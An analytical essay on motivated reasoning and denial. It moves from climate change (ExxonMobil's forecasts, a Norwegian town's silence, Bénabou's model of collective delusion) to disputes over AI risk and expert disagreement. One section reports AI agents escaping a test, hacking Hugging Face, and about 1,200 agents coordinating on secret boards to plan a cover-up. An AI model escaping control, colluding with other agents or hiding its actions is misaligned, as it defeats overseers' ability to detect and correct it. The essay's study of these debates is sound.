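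Prior beliefs can distort how believers in climate change remember the weather, just as they can for sceptics. Rural households in Bangladesh who thought that droughts had become more frequent tended to overestimate how many they had lived through. They may have wanted to be right, or they may have filled gaps in their memory with what they expected.

Some Republicans and independents who did not believe in climate change felt manipulated and pressured when they read that scientists agree about it. Anger at a message suggests that a person finds it unwelcome, but people also resent what they take to be propaganda. A later study did not find the same reaction. The reviewers say that researchers need to test people's motives more directly before attributing a result to motivated reasoning.

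In an experiment mentioned by Druckman and McGrath, Kahan and colleagues found that people who favoured free markets judged evidence of climate change more credible after reading about geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate, as a solution. This supports the idea that people accept a problem more readily when they find the remedy more acceptable. Moral framing has had mixed results. In one study, conservatives became much more concerned about climate change when a message appealed to protecting their homeland, but other researchers have found no benefit from some moral appeals of this kind.

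### What party loyalty can and cannot explain

The link between political identity and belief in climate change is well established. It appears in many countries and is especially strong in the United States, and knowing more science does not remove it. Experiments also show that people's opinions of a policy can depend on which party supports it, and that asking them to justify their view can weaken this effect.

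There is much less evidence that people doubt climate science because they wish it were false. Campbell and Kay's experiments give this claim some direct support, but their samples were small and their participants may have drawn conclusions about who was making the forecast. Stoetzer and Zimmermann had far more participants and found no such effect, although they tested only the wish to excuse a small selfish act. Group loyalty remains the most plausible motive, but it is the hardest to test because researchers cannot randomly assign people to a political party.

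Knowing that someone votes Republican makes it easier to predict whether they doubt climate science than to explain why. A Republican sceptic may want to stay on good terms with friends, dread a carbon tax, distrust climate scientists, or have heard about the subject only from people who distrust those scientists. A campaigner who wrongly assumes that someone is in denial might try to help the sceptic face their fears instead of finding a scientist they trust and would listen to.

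## Can a company or a community be in denial?

Polls and experiments on climate change measure denial in individuals. That approach doesn't fit two well-documented cases. An oil company publicly cast doubt on its own scientists' forecasts, and people in a Norwegian town accepted that the climate was changing but kept the subject out of public life. A company or a town has no feelings to protect, so calling it "in denial" has to describe the people in it and how they deal with one another.

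### What ExxonMobil's scientists forecast

In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at the oil company Exxon, privately warned its management committee that carbon dioxide could make the earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Exxon later built its own climate models, and in 1999 it merged with Mobil to form ExxonMobil.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists and found 16 projections of global temperature, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic colleagues. The other four came from outside research that company scientists had reported.

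The researchers compared each projection with the warming observed up to 2019. Ten of the 16 matched within the margin of error. A good climate model can still give a bad forecast if its users misjudge future emissions, so the researchers also compared the warming each projection showed for a given increase in greenhouse gases. On that test, 12 of the 16 matched. The company's scientists expected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for independent scientists of the period.

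The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which compares it with a forecast of no warming at all. In simplified form:

skill score = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of forecasting no warming)

Suppose the world warms by 0.20°C per decade and the projection was 0.15°C. The projection is off by 0.05°C, a quarter of the 0.20°C error from forecasting no warming, so it scores 75%. The company's projections scored 67% on average, and 18 academic and government projections scored 69%. The forecasts that James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

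A diagnosis of denial depends on whether the company's scientists expected about as much warming as other scientists did, which they did, and not on how accurate their forecasts proved, which nobody could know in 1982. Supran and Oreskes are not neutral, since both have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their oil shares. The Rockefeller Family Fund also helped pay for Supran and colleagues' work. But the documents are public, so anyone who distrusts the researchers can repeat the comparison.

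### What the company said in public

Supran and colleagues set the forecasts beside the company's later statements:

| What company scientists had concluded | What the company said in public |
|---|---|
| Human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000 (reports from 1979 to 1985). | Uncertainties still limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change (2004). |
| Carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million would make the world 1.3°C warmer than at 450 (1982). | "We do not really know" what the difference would be, because the models are not good enough (Rex Tillerson, chief executive, 2015). |
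| Warming would outweigh any natural cooling (1977). | People in the 1970s had worried about global cooling (2001). |
| Every projection ruled out the possibility that humans would cause no warming. | Science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming (Lee Raymond, chief executive, 2000). |

An internal memo of 1988 had advised the company to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. ExxonMobil maintains that its critics have accused it falsely, but Supran dismisses that defence in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). In the company's favour, of the 12 documents that contained projections, its scientists published five in the open scientific literature, so they were not hiding their work from other researchers. The uncertainty was also real in 1988, since the Intergovernmental Panel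 on Climate Change did not declare until 1995 that scientists had detected a human effect on global temperature. That makes the memo easier to defend than Raymond's statement, which came five years after the panel's announcement.

The contrast between the company's private forecasts and its public statements points to strategic denial. If its researchers had been reasoning towards a comfortable answer, their forecasts should have been too low, but they were about right. The distortion appeared only when the company addressed the public. General Groves similarly played down radiation to senators after his own teams had confirmed its effects. Helping the company's executives face their fears would not have changed statements they made for commercial reasons.

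The evidence is weaker for any particular person. The scientists who forecast warming in 1982 and the chief executive who doubted it in 2000 were different people, and Raymond may have believed what he said. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, suggests testing people's beliefs by looking at what they do when nobody is monitoring them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a house at the peak of the market. They had apparently come to believe that prices would keep rising. A similar test for oil executives would be whether they planned their own pipelines and platforms for a warmer world. Bénabou also points out that most corporate misconduct involves self-serving excuses as well as greed, so an executive could begin by misleading the public and end up believing what they said.

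### The wider campaign

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes a campaign that went well beyond one company. A few American physicists who had become prominent during the Cold War, including Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and, later, global warming. In 1984 Seitz and two colleagues founded the George C. Marshall Institute to defend President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. After the Cold War, the institute became a leading source of doubt about climate science.

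Oreskes and Conway argue that these men acted mainly from political conviction. They had spent their careers opposing communism, and they saw environmental regulation as a step towards it. That sounds more like solution aversion than strategic denial. The two can work together, because a company that wants to delay regulation can pay to publicise the views of sincere doubters instead of hiring people to lie.

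Such campaigners have changed their arguments over time. For *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021) collected 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs had published between 1998 and 2020. Volunteers who knew climate science well labelled a sample of paragraphs by the claims they contained. The researchers then trained a language model to sort the rest under five headings: warming isn't happening, humans aren't causing it, it won't be bad, solutions won't work, and climate science or the climate movement can't be trusted.

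At first the think tanks attacked solutions about as much as they attacked science and its supporters. After 2008 they mostly attacked solutions. In the spring of 2009, as the House of Representatives prepared to pass a bill to limit emissions, more than 40% of their claims were that climate policy would do harm. These figures are rough, because in a test the model found only 55% of the paragraphs that made this claim. Bloggers continued to attack science and scientists more than anything else.

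The think tanks' claims about harmful policy rose when politicians announced a bill and again before a vote, which looks like campaigning, though a believer in the five-stage model might see a move from denial to bargaining. The timing doesn't show whether the campaigners were sincere, because honest opponents of a bill also speak up when it is about to pass. Saying that a policy costs too much isn't necessarily denial either. Coan and colleagues classified claims without judging whether they were true, and acknowledge that some, such as support for nuclear power, are also common among mainstream scholars.

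Politicians have added new arguments without giving up the old ones. *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (Coan, Malla and colleagues, 2026) examined speeches in the US Congress since 1994 and found that attacks on climate solutions had multiplied while rejection of the science continued at a lower level. Republicans were about 12 times as likely as Democrats to make a contrarian claim. Members from areas with more fossil fuel jobs, or with more campaign money from the industry, were also more likely to make one, but these differences were much smaller than the difference between the parties.

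Think tanks' funding is also linked to the arguments they make. The 2021 study by Coan and colleagues had funding data for 14 think tanks. Those that relied more on ten leading conservative donors, including the ExxonMobil Foundation, attacked science more and policy less. With only 14 organisations, the study cannot show whether the donors changed what think tanks said or chose those they already agreed with.

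Organised campaigns to spread doubt also leave much inaction unexplained. The climate researcher Mike Hulme thinks *Merchants of Doubt* and similar books assume that people would act if nobody had misled them. In *My 2011 ‘Climate Book of the Year’*, Hulme (2026) says that blaming oil companies is inadequate, and he recommends a study of people whom nobody had misled.

### Silence in a Norwegian town

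The sociologist Kari Norgaard spent most of a year, in 2000 and 2001, in a community of about 12,000 people in western Norway, to which she gave the pseudonym Bygdaby. She interviewed residents, read the newspapers and went to meetings. *We Don't Really Want to Know* (2006) reports that the first snow came in late January, about two months late, and the local ski area had to open with only artificial snow. Residents often linked the strange weather to climate change. Norgaard met one man who said he wasn't concerned and a couple who raised some doubts, but nobody who dismissed the problem as insignificant.

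Yet climate change did not come up when Norgaard attended strategy meetings of political, voluntary and environmental groups. Hulme adds that residents did not write letters to the editor about it, pressure politicians or cut their use of fossil fuels. The press may have been less silent. Norgaard wrote in 2006 that the local newspaper did not discuss global warming, but Hulme says that local and national papers explicitly linked it to the warm winter.

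Norgaard calls this "socially organized denial", in which people ignore something together by following shared norms about what to notice, feel and talk about. In Bygdaby it was normal to lament the missing snow, since the weather is an accepted subject of small talk, but it would have been harder to bring up what Norway should do about its oil. In Stanley Cohen's terms this is implicatory denial, because the residents accepted the facts but did not act on them.

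Norgaard thinks the norms protected people from unpleasant feelings. Her paper *People want to protect themselves a little bit* lists fear about the future, helplessness, guilt, and threats to their sense of who they were. Norwegians thought of themselves as close to nature and generous to the poor, but they owed much of their prosperity to oil. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' review of her book, residents managed these feelings through stoicism, good deeds, distraction and comparisons with Americans. A man who felt guilty about Norwegian oil could remind himself that Americans polluted more.

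Some residents described the avoidance themselves. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an extract from her book, Norgaard recalls one who held his hands in front of his eyes and said, "People want to protect themselves a bit." Another said that it was depressing to think about melting ice and floods. This is better evidence than the surveys on nuclear war could offer, because the residents were not only calm but also said that they found the subject painful and that people avoided it. In *Living in Denial* (2015), a review of the book, Eloise Harding contrasts the residents with right-wing politicians who reject climate science, because the residents had no interest in deceiving anyone but themselves.

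Norgaard also argues that the silence served Norway's economic interests. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why anyone kept quiet. A farmer who avoids the subject at dinner isn't trying to protect oil exports, and bringing it up wouldn't reduce them.

One objection is that the residents were powerless. A letter to the local newspaper could not bring back the snow, so they had little reason to write one. Norgaard lists helplessness among the feelings people avoided, but feeling helpless can also reflect an accurate judgement. Utne Reader's *At What Levels Is Denial Really Holding Us Back?* reports that many social scientists instead attribute slow progress to competition between countries. If they are right, the residents would have changed very little by talking openly about their fears.

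The residents may also have had other priorities. Ruth Greenspan Bell, a reviewer whom Hulme quotes, concluded from the book that people's present needs and comforts outweighed vaguer concerns about the future. People can set such priorities without deceiving themselves, just as they can stay silent about nuclear war without self-deception.

Norgaard has a partial answer to both objections. The same residents did a good deal of political work on behalf of the wider world, so they were not indifferent to distant problems in general. But people who give money to relieve a famine can usually see how it helps, while the effect of a letter about the climate is less clear. A stronger test would compare climate change with another distant problem that residents thought equally serious and hard to influence. If they discussed that problem freely and avoided only the one that implicated Norway, guilt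 would be a better explanation than powerlessness.

### When one person's denial encourages another's

Norms can keep people quiet, but they don't explain why a group would come to believe something false. In Bénabou's model, everyone in a group sees the same bad news, and each person either accepts it or finds a way to ignore it. Denial can spread even though nobody punishes dissent or has private information that others could learn by watching them, because one person's denial changes how painful the truth is for everyone else.

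A small invented example with two people shows how. Ida and Jon own equal shares of a business and have just read a bad report on its main project. Each can stop work on the project or carry on:

- Each partner who carries on will lose the business £10,000, which is £5,000 for each owner. Carrying on also takes effort worth £1,000.
- If the report had been good, each partner who carried on would instead have earned the business £10,000.
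- While they wait for the outcome, they feel dread worth half of any loss they expect and pleasure worth half of any profit they expect.

A partner who accepts that the report is bad stops, while a partner in denial treats it as good, carries on and expects the other partner to do the same. The partner in denial expects to receive £10,000, half of the £20,000 that two partners would earn, and looking forward to it brings pleasure worth £5,000.

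Denial costs Ida £6,000 whatever Jon does, made up of her effort and her share of the loss she causes. If Jon faces the facts, she has no loss to dread, so denial brings her only the £5,000 of pleasure and isn't worth it. If Jon is in denial, she will lose £5,000 because of him, and knowing this causes her £2,500 of dread. Denial now removes the dread as well as giving her the pleasure. It is worth £7,500 to her, which is more than it costs. Her total in each case, in thousands of pounds, is:

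| | Jon faces the facts | Jon is in denial |
|---|---|---|
| Ida faces the facts | 0 | −7.5 |
| Ida is in denial | −1 | −6 |

Jon is in the same position as Ida. If both face the facts, neither has a reason to stop. If both are in denial, each ends up £6,000 worse off, but neither would gain by being the first to face the truth. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

The example assumes that people in denial are completely convinced. In Bénabou's main version, they know that they tend to ignore bad news, so good news never fully reassures them. With the example's figures, joint denial would then last only if the partners had initially thought the report was at least 85% likely to be good. Groups that start out optimistic are therefore more at risk of joint denial.

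The effect reverses when one person's optimism helps the others. If Jon's misplaced confidence made him work harder on something that was still worth doing, Ida's prospects would improve and she would find the bad news easier to accept. The model also implies that denial spreads from managers to workers, because workers can lose their jobs through a manager's mistakes, while a worker's mistakes do the manager little harm.

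Bénabou mentions global warming as a problem that could produce collective denial, since nobody can escape the results of other people's choices. But the model fits Bygdaby less well than it first appears to, because the neighbours' denial could not make the climate noticeably worse for anyone in the town. If residents were responding to other people's denial as the model describes, it should have been the denial of large polluters such as the United States. In Norgaard's explanation, residents were influenced instead by what their neighbours were willing to talk about.

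### How to test the model

When Bénabou published the model, he noted that no one had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and he relied partly on case histories. Employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension savings in its shares, although they could have sold at almost any time. They evidently trusted the company, but that may have been because its managers deceived them.

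The reversal offers a better test of Bénabou's model. Researchers could pair people in a joint project, give both partners the same bad news and pay them for accurate forecasts. In some pairs, a partner who ignored the news would harm the other person. In the rest, ignoring it would help the other person. The model predicts that learning of a partner's denial will make people less realistic in the first case and more realistic in the second. If people simply copy those around them, they should become less realistic in both.

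One result counts against the model's assumption that people become more prone to denial as the loss they would have to face grows. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, larger threatened losses did not clearly increase wishful thinking. Their task involved judging patterns on a screen, so the result may not apply to a failing business, but it is a direct test of the assumption.

Bénabou also worked out a second version, in which people avoid bad news before it arrives instead of explaining it away afterwards. In this version, ignorance spreads when other people's ignorance adds to the risks each person faces. It has more support, since dread did lead people to avoid information in the herpes experiment, and it is closer to what Norgaard heard in Bygdaby. A researcher could test it in such a town by showing some people evidence that large countries were cutting emissions and others evidence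 that they were not, then offering everyone a free forecast of local snowfall in 2050. If Bénabou is right, more of the second group should turn the forecast down.

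## What evidence is there that warnings about AI are dismissed for motivated reasons?

Residents of Bygdaby told Norgaard that they avoided the subject of climate change because it was painful. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suspected that people reject unwelcome claims about machines for a similar reason. One of the objections he answered to the idea that machines could think, which he named "Heads in the Sand", held that the consequences would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so".

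Turing thought the hope that machines cannot think influenced most people who considered the subject, though they seldom said so openly, because they like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected the feeling to be quite strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do. He did not think the objection was substantial enough to refute, and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

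Turing offered no evidence for this beyond his own impression, and he was writing about whether machines could think, not whether they were dangerous. The same paper also gives an explanation for disbelief that doesn't involve a wish to be comforted. People have seen thousands of machines, most of them ugly and each good for one narrow purpose, and they conclude that machines have to be like that. Turing thought people had been incredulous when they first heard what digital computers could do because they had generalised too far from the machines they knew.

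### How disbelief about AI became "denial"

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how technical audiences react when they first hear about the risks of advanced AI. Some deny the problem is real. Others deflect it by saying that nobody can solve it, that other things matter more, or that it is best not to mention it. Others propose an instant solution. In Stanley Cohen's terms, the first reaction is literal denial and the second is close to implicatory denial. But Russell says only that some of the reasons people give for denying the problem resemble wishful thinking, and he calls others "more substantial".

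Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, adapted language from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial to define AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. But AI researchers, unlike climate scientists, have no such consensus. Yampolskiy points to open letters with thousands of signatures, but he also records that a panel of AI experts in 2009 was sceptical about any large-scale loss of control. In a later survey of thousands of researchers, a minority of about 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

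Yampolskiy partly allows for this. He reserves the word "denial" for people who reject the risks of existing systems, and says it is reasonable to call doubts about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) scepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system. Several of the causes he lists for scepticism are not motives, such as having no training in AI safety, not having read the literature, or having met only weak versions of the argument.

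He also accuses AI developers of a conflict of interest. He argues that their careers, reputations and stock options depend on AI, so they find it hard to accept that it may be unsafe, and he compares them with tobacco and oil companies. He quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggested that people may reject news of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. Turing gave the same explanation, which is still a hypothesis.

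*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptical arguments, distinguishes denialists from sceptics somewhat differently. In it, denialists dismiss the idea that AI poses dangers, while sceptics accept that it poses some risk but doubt how large it is. This classifies people by their conclusions rather than their reasons for reaching them. Someone who decided after years of study that the danger was negligible would be a denialist, while someone who settled on a low estimate because they could not bear a high one would be a sceptic.

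The survey's introduction promises to reveal the critics' motivations, at least implicitly, but the survey later acknowledges that it cannot in good faith say whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive. The later statement is more accurate, because published arguments alone are poor evidence of motive.

### The summer of 2026

The charge of denial reached a much wider public after AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, began acting outside their developers' control. Futrelle (2026) recounts the events in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. In late July OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents. In late August independent researchers whom OpenAI had brought in reported that about 1,200 agents had used secret message boards to coordinate the attack and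 plan how to cover it up.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon's post was viewed more than 100 million times within days. A very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views. Viewers may not have read the posts or agreed with them, but these figures do not suggest that the public was avoiding the subject.

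The "deniers" in Futrelle's title include progressive critics of AI. He complains that many of them dismissed the reports as marketing by companies that wanted their products to seem powerful. Earlier, the newsletter Platformer quoted a social media user who called the Hugging Face attack "basically a marketing pitch for their models", and compared people who respond this way with climate deniers who say that scientists are in it for the money.

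Whether this was denial depends on when people said it and what they were rejecting. In July the news came from a company that profits from a reputation for powerful technology, so readers could reasonably discount it. By September there had been an outside investigation and the police were involved, so anyone who still called the attack a stunt was rejecting a fact they had good reason to believe. Hubinger's estimate, however, is a forecast, and a person can accept every detail of the Hugging Face attack and still think extinction is very unlikely.

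It is also hard to see what comfort these critics gained, since people who dislike AI companies should welcome evidence that the companies have lost control of their products. If they had a motive, it was more likely reluctance to concede that the technology is capable, or loyalty to others who call it hype. In response to the charge, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter of a podcast by the AI critics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, cites activists who oppose data centres, unions that fight the devaluing of work and artists who object to the theft of their art. These people think AI is harmful, but they are worried about other harms.

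Some of the hostility to warnings may be calculated. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have amplified the claim that concern about AI safety is a paid influence campaign. If they know this claim is false, they are engaging in strategic denial. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

The word "denial" is now used very loosely. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, applies it to people who underrate AI's importance. His usage would therefore exclude an optimist who expects AI to transform the world harmlessly, while Yampolskiy's would include them. Mind Matters (2026) complains that an essay described society as being in denial about AI, the first stage of grief, without naming anyone who was.

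### What a convert can tell us

One prominent researcher has given himself as an example. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to develop the methods behind modern AI, began to warn in 2023 that AI might destroy humanity. He described his change of mind that August in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of AI and understood the argument, but had not taken in what it meant for his own career. He carried on working and felt good about it, "somehow looking the other way".

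He explained that accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his life's work, and that people tend to brush such thoughts aside or find reassuring arguments. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, his first reaction was to look for its failures, which resembles the extra scrutiny that people give to unwelcome evidence.

But the same account also includes honest reasons for his earlier view. Bengio had thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that they hardly seemed a threat. Within a month or two of ChatGPT's release, its command of language had impressed him, and by the following summer he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. A careful scientist would also look for a new system's failures. The evidence had changed by 2023, while his career and self-image mattered to him as much as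 they had in 2019.

Bengio could still have been biased earlier, because a motive could have slowed his response without preventing it. In Andrew Little's model, a biased person can still respond to evidence. The best evidence of a motive is Bengio's memory of understanding Russell's argument and feeling nothing. But someone who thinks a danger is a century away may feel little about it for that reason alone.

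Bengio now describes his past more harshly. Fortune (2026) quoted him in January as saying that people "don't even allow certain thoughts to arise" if those thoughts threaten who they think they are. In an open letter to researchers at AI companies, published that October in the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe so that he could keep doing work he loved. He now describes the long timelines that were his main honest reason in 2023 as something he "used to tell" himself.

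The later version may be more candid, or hindsight may have shaped it. Someone who now finds the danger obvious will naturally wonder how they missed it, and bias is an easy explanation. In the letter, Bengio also urges employees to leave the companies and promotes LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safer AI, to which the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He may be entirely sincere, but a story about escaping self-deception suits an appeal to others to do the same.

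Testimony like his helps show that people can dismiss warnings for motivated reasons. A leading researcher says he understood an argument but kept it at a distance because it threatened his work, and others can check whether they have done the same. His account gives little evidence of how common this is, because researchers who doubted the danger for good reasons and still doubt it have no change of mind to write about. Someone who had stopped worrying about AI could also say, just as sincerely, that their earlier worry came from anxious friends.

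In 2023, Bengio wrote that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his own thinking, and he asked people on both sides of the debate to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

### What do the experts disagree about?

Surveys can reach researchers who were never persuaded by the warnings. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and how well they knew certain technical terms. Field had emailed 1,090 people, so only about one in ten responded, and those interested in safety were probably more willing to do so. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

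Field thinks that unfamiliarity with terms such as "instrumental convergence" explains some of the scepticism. This is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, because these help with almost any aim. Only 21% of the experts knew the term fairly well or better. Experts who knew it better were less likely to think that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI (a correlation of −0.30) or that catastrophic risks were overstated (−0.23).

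These relationships are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for:

(−0.30)² = 0.09 and (−0.23)² ≈ 0.05

Familiarity with the term accounts for about 9% of the variation in the first belief and 5% in the second. Causation could also run the other way, since researchers who find the subject unconvincing have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

The experts' unfamiliarity with the literature doesn't necessarily mean that they avoided it out of fear, because researchers are often ignorant of things outside their own speciality. For example, 43% of them had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", a standard and unthreatening idea in machine learning.

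Field also found that experts' beliefs came in clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could turn it off and that warnings were overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that might escape control. This difference in outlook describes the disagreement better than unfamiliarity does, but it is not a separate cause, because anyone who thinks AI will be a tool has good reason to think people could turn it off.

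Participants also read a short passage, either one of three warnings or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the passages clearly changed their views. Field suggests that people may have been defensive, but a passage that takes a few minutes to read probably tells an expert little that is new. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so it could have missed a modest effect.

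In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a more thorough attempt, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes such an effort as months of structured discussion among small groups of opposing experts that produced little convergence. Both sides held their ground, which need not mean they were stubborn. They differed over forecasts and over how AI would cause harm, and no discussion could settle those questions in a few months.

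Koçak and colleagues studied disagreement without bringing anyone together. They used language models to break down what guests had said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. For each conclusion, the models identified the supporting premises and sorted them into types. Two human reviewers checked a sample. On existential risk, meaning mainly the risk of human extinction, there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers compared the arguments in pairs and looked for the premises where each pair first parted ways:

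| Type of premise | Share of the arguments | Share of the underlying disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (how one thing leads to another) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, considers it effectively zero. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

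If sceptics were mostly in literal denial, we would expect them to dispute established facts, but they did so fairly rarely. However, the podcasts date from before the agent incidents, when there were fewer alarming facts to dispute. The result also does not rule out motivated reasoning. Kunda argued that people believe what they want only as far as they can build a case for it. It is much easier to build such a case about a forecast than about an established fact, and this applies equally to the pessimists. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests argued as they did, and note that what people say in public may differ from the reasoning that led them to a belief.

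So unfamiliarity explains a little of the disagreement among experts, but most of it consists of differing expectations about the technology. Neither study measured whether people wanted AI to be safe before they decided that it was.

### The arguments that sceptics make

People who attribute scepticism about AI risk to denial tend to skip the sceptics' reasons. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out and criticise three sceptical arguments that are common in the media in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The researchers are not neutral, since one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but they do try to state each argument's premises fairly.

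The **distraction argument** is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates and draws attention away from present harms such as biased systems, misinformation and loss of privacy. In a current version, *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that tobacco companies defended themselves by spreading doubt about the harm they did, whereas AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks.

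Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that interest in present harms has held steady or grown. They note that California's governor signed several laws on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. This dispute is about priorities and who benefits from a warning, so a person could think extinction quite possible and still believe that companies exploit the fear of it.

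According to the **argument from human frailty**, AI can endanger humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed and malice. On this view, there are good reasons to tackle those failings anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. Swoboda and colleagues respond that researchers may have to study such scenarios to learn which failings matter most, and that humanity may get only one chance to respond correctly.

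The **checkpoints argument** is that people would have many opportunities to stop a dangerous AI, because they would first have to build it, then supply it with energy and computer chips, automate the whole economy and give it access to weapons. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a computer that could cause doomsday was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI was killing them and turn it off. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

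Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would hold, because a superintelligence could manipulate markets and people to get what it needed. Sceptics can object that this assumes the abilities in dispute. The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence that noticing is harder than Schmidt supposed. According to Platformer, OpenAI did not notice the attack for several days, although the agents were not superhumanly intelligent. However, the agents left tens of thousands of messages describing what they had done, so investigators could reconstruct it afterwards.

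Evidence can count for or against each of these arguments, whatever its supporters want to be true. A sceptic might hold one of them for a bad reason, but identifying that reason would not show that the argument is wrong.

### Do people with more at stake see less danger?

Yampolskiy's charge of a conflict of interest makes a prediction that researchers can check. People whose income and status depend on AI should rate its dangers lower than people who know as much but have less to lose. Field's survey allows a rough comparison, since it gives average answers by occupation on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

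| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

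In the table, "human-level AI" stands for Field's definition of artificial general intelligence, a system better at scientific research than the best human scientists. People in industry were slightly more dismissive than academics on the first two statements and slightly less so on the other three. The survey included only 18 people from industry and 73 academics. Individual answers to the first statement had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the uncertainty in the gap between the two groups is roughly:

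standard error = 1.19 × √(1/18 + 1/73) ≈ 0.31

The gap is 0.30, which could easily be due to chance. Academics also have careers to protect, so both groups being compared have a stake in AI.

Safety researchers stand out much more clearly, but at most ten of them took part, and Field had recruited most of them through a fellowship on AI safety. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose safety research. Safety researchers' jobs would also matter less if the danger were small, so a large gap between them and everyone else would not show which group was biased.

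Field did measure one thing experts wanted, by asking how soon people should build human-level AI. Those who wanted it soon tended to agree that people could always turn off an AI (3.4 on average), while those who wanted it never to be built disagreed (1.8). Motivated reasoning is one explanation, since the first group may trust the off switch because it wants the technology. It is equally plausible that the group wants the technology because it thinks AI is controllable. Because of this identification problem, a survey that asks both questions at once cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

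Statements by people inside the AI companies fit badly with the prediction that their interests would lead them to dismiss warnings. Hubinger works for Anthropic and puts the risk of extinction above 10%. Bengio says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave speeches to the United Nations Security Council very similar to his own. Coxon described an atmosphere "of almost resignation" among his colleagues. He said some of them saw a decent chance that AI would spiral out of control, but accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as they could.

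This looks more like implicatory denial than literal denial, though it may also be a considered judgement. A researcher who believes rivals would build the same system less carefully has a reason to stay. Bengio thinks competition pushes companies to see whatever they do as beneficial. He may be right, but he also grants that there are real reasons to continue, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

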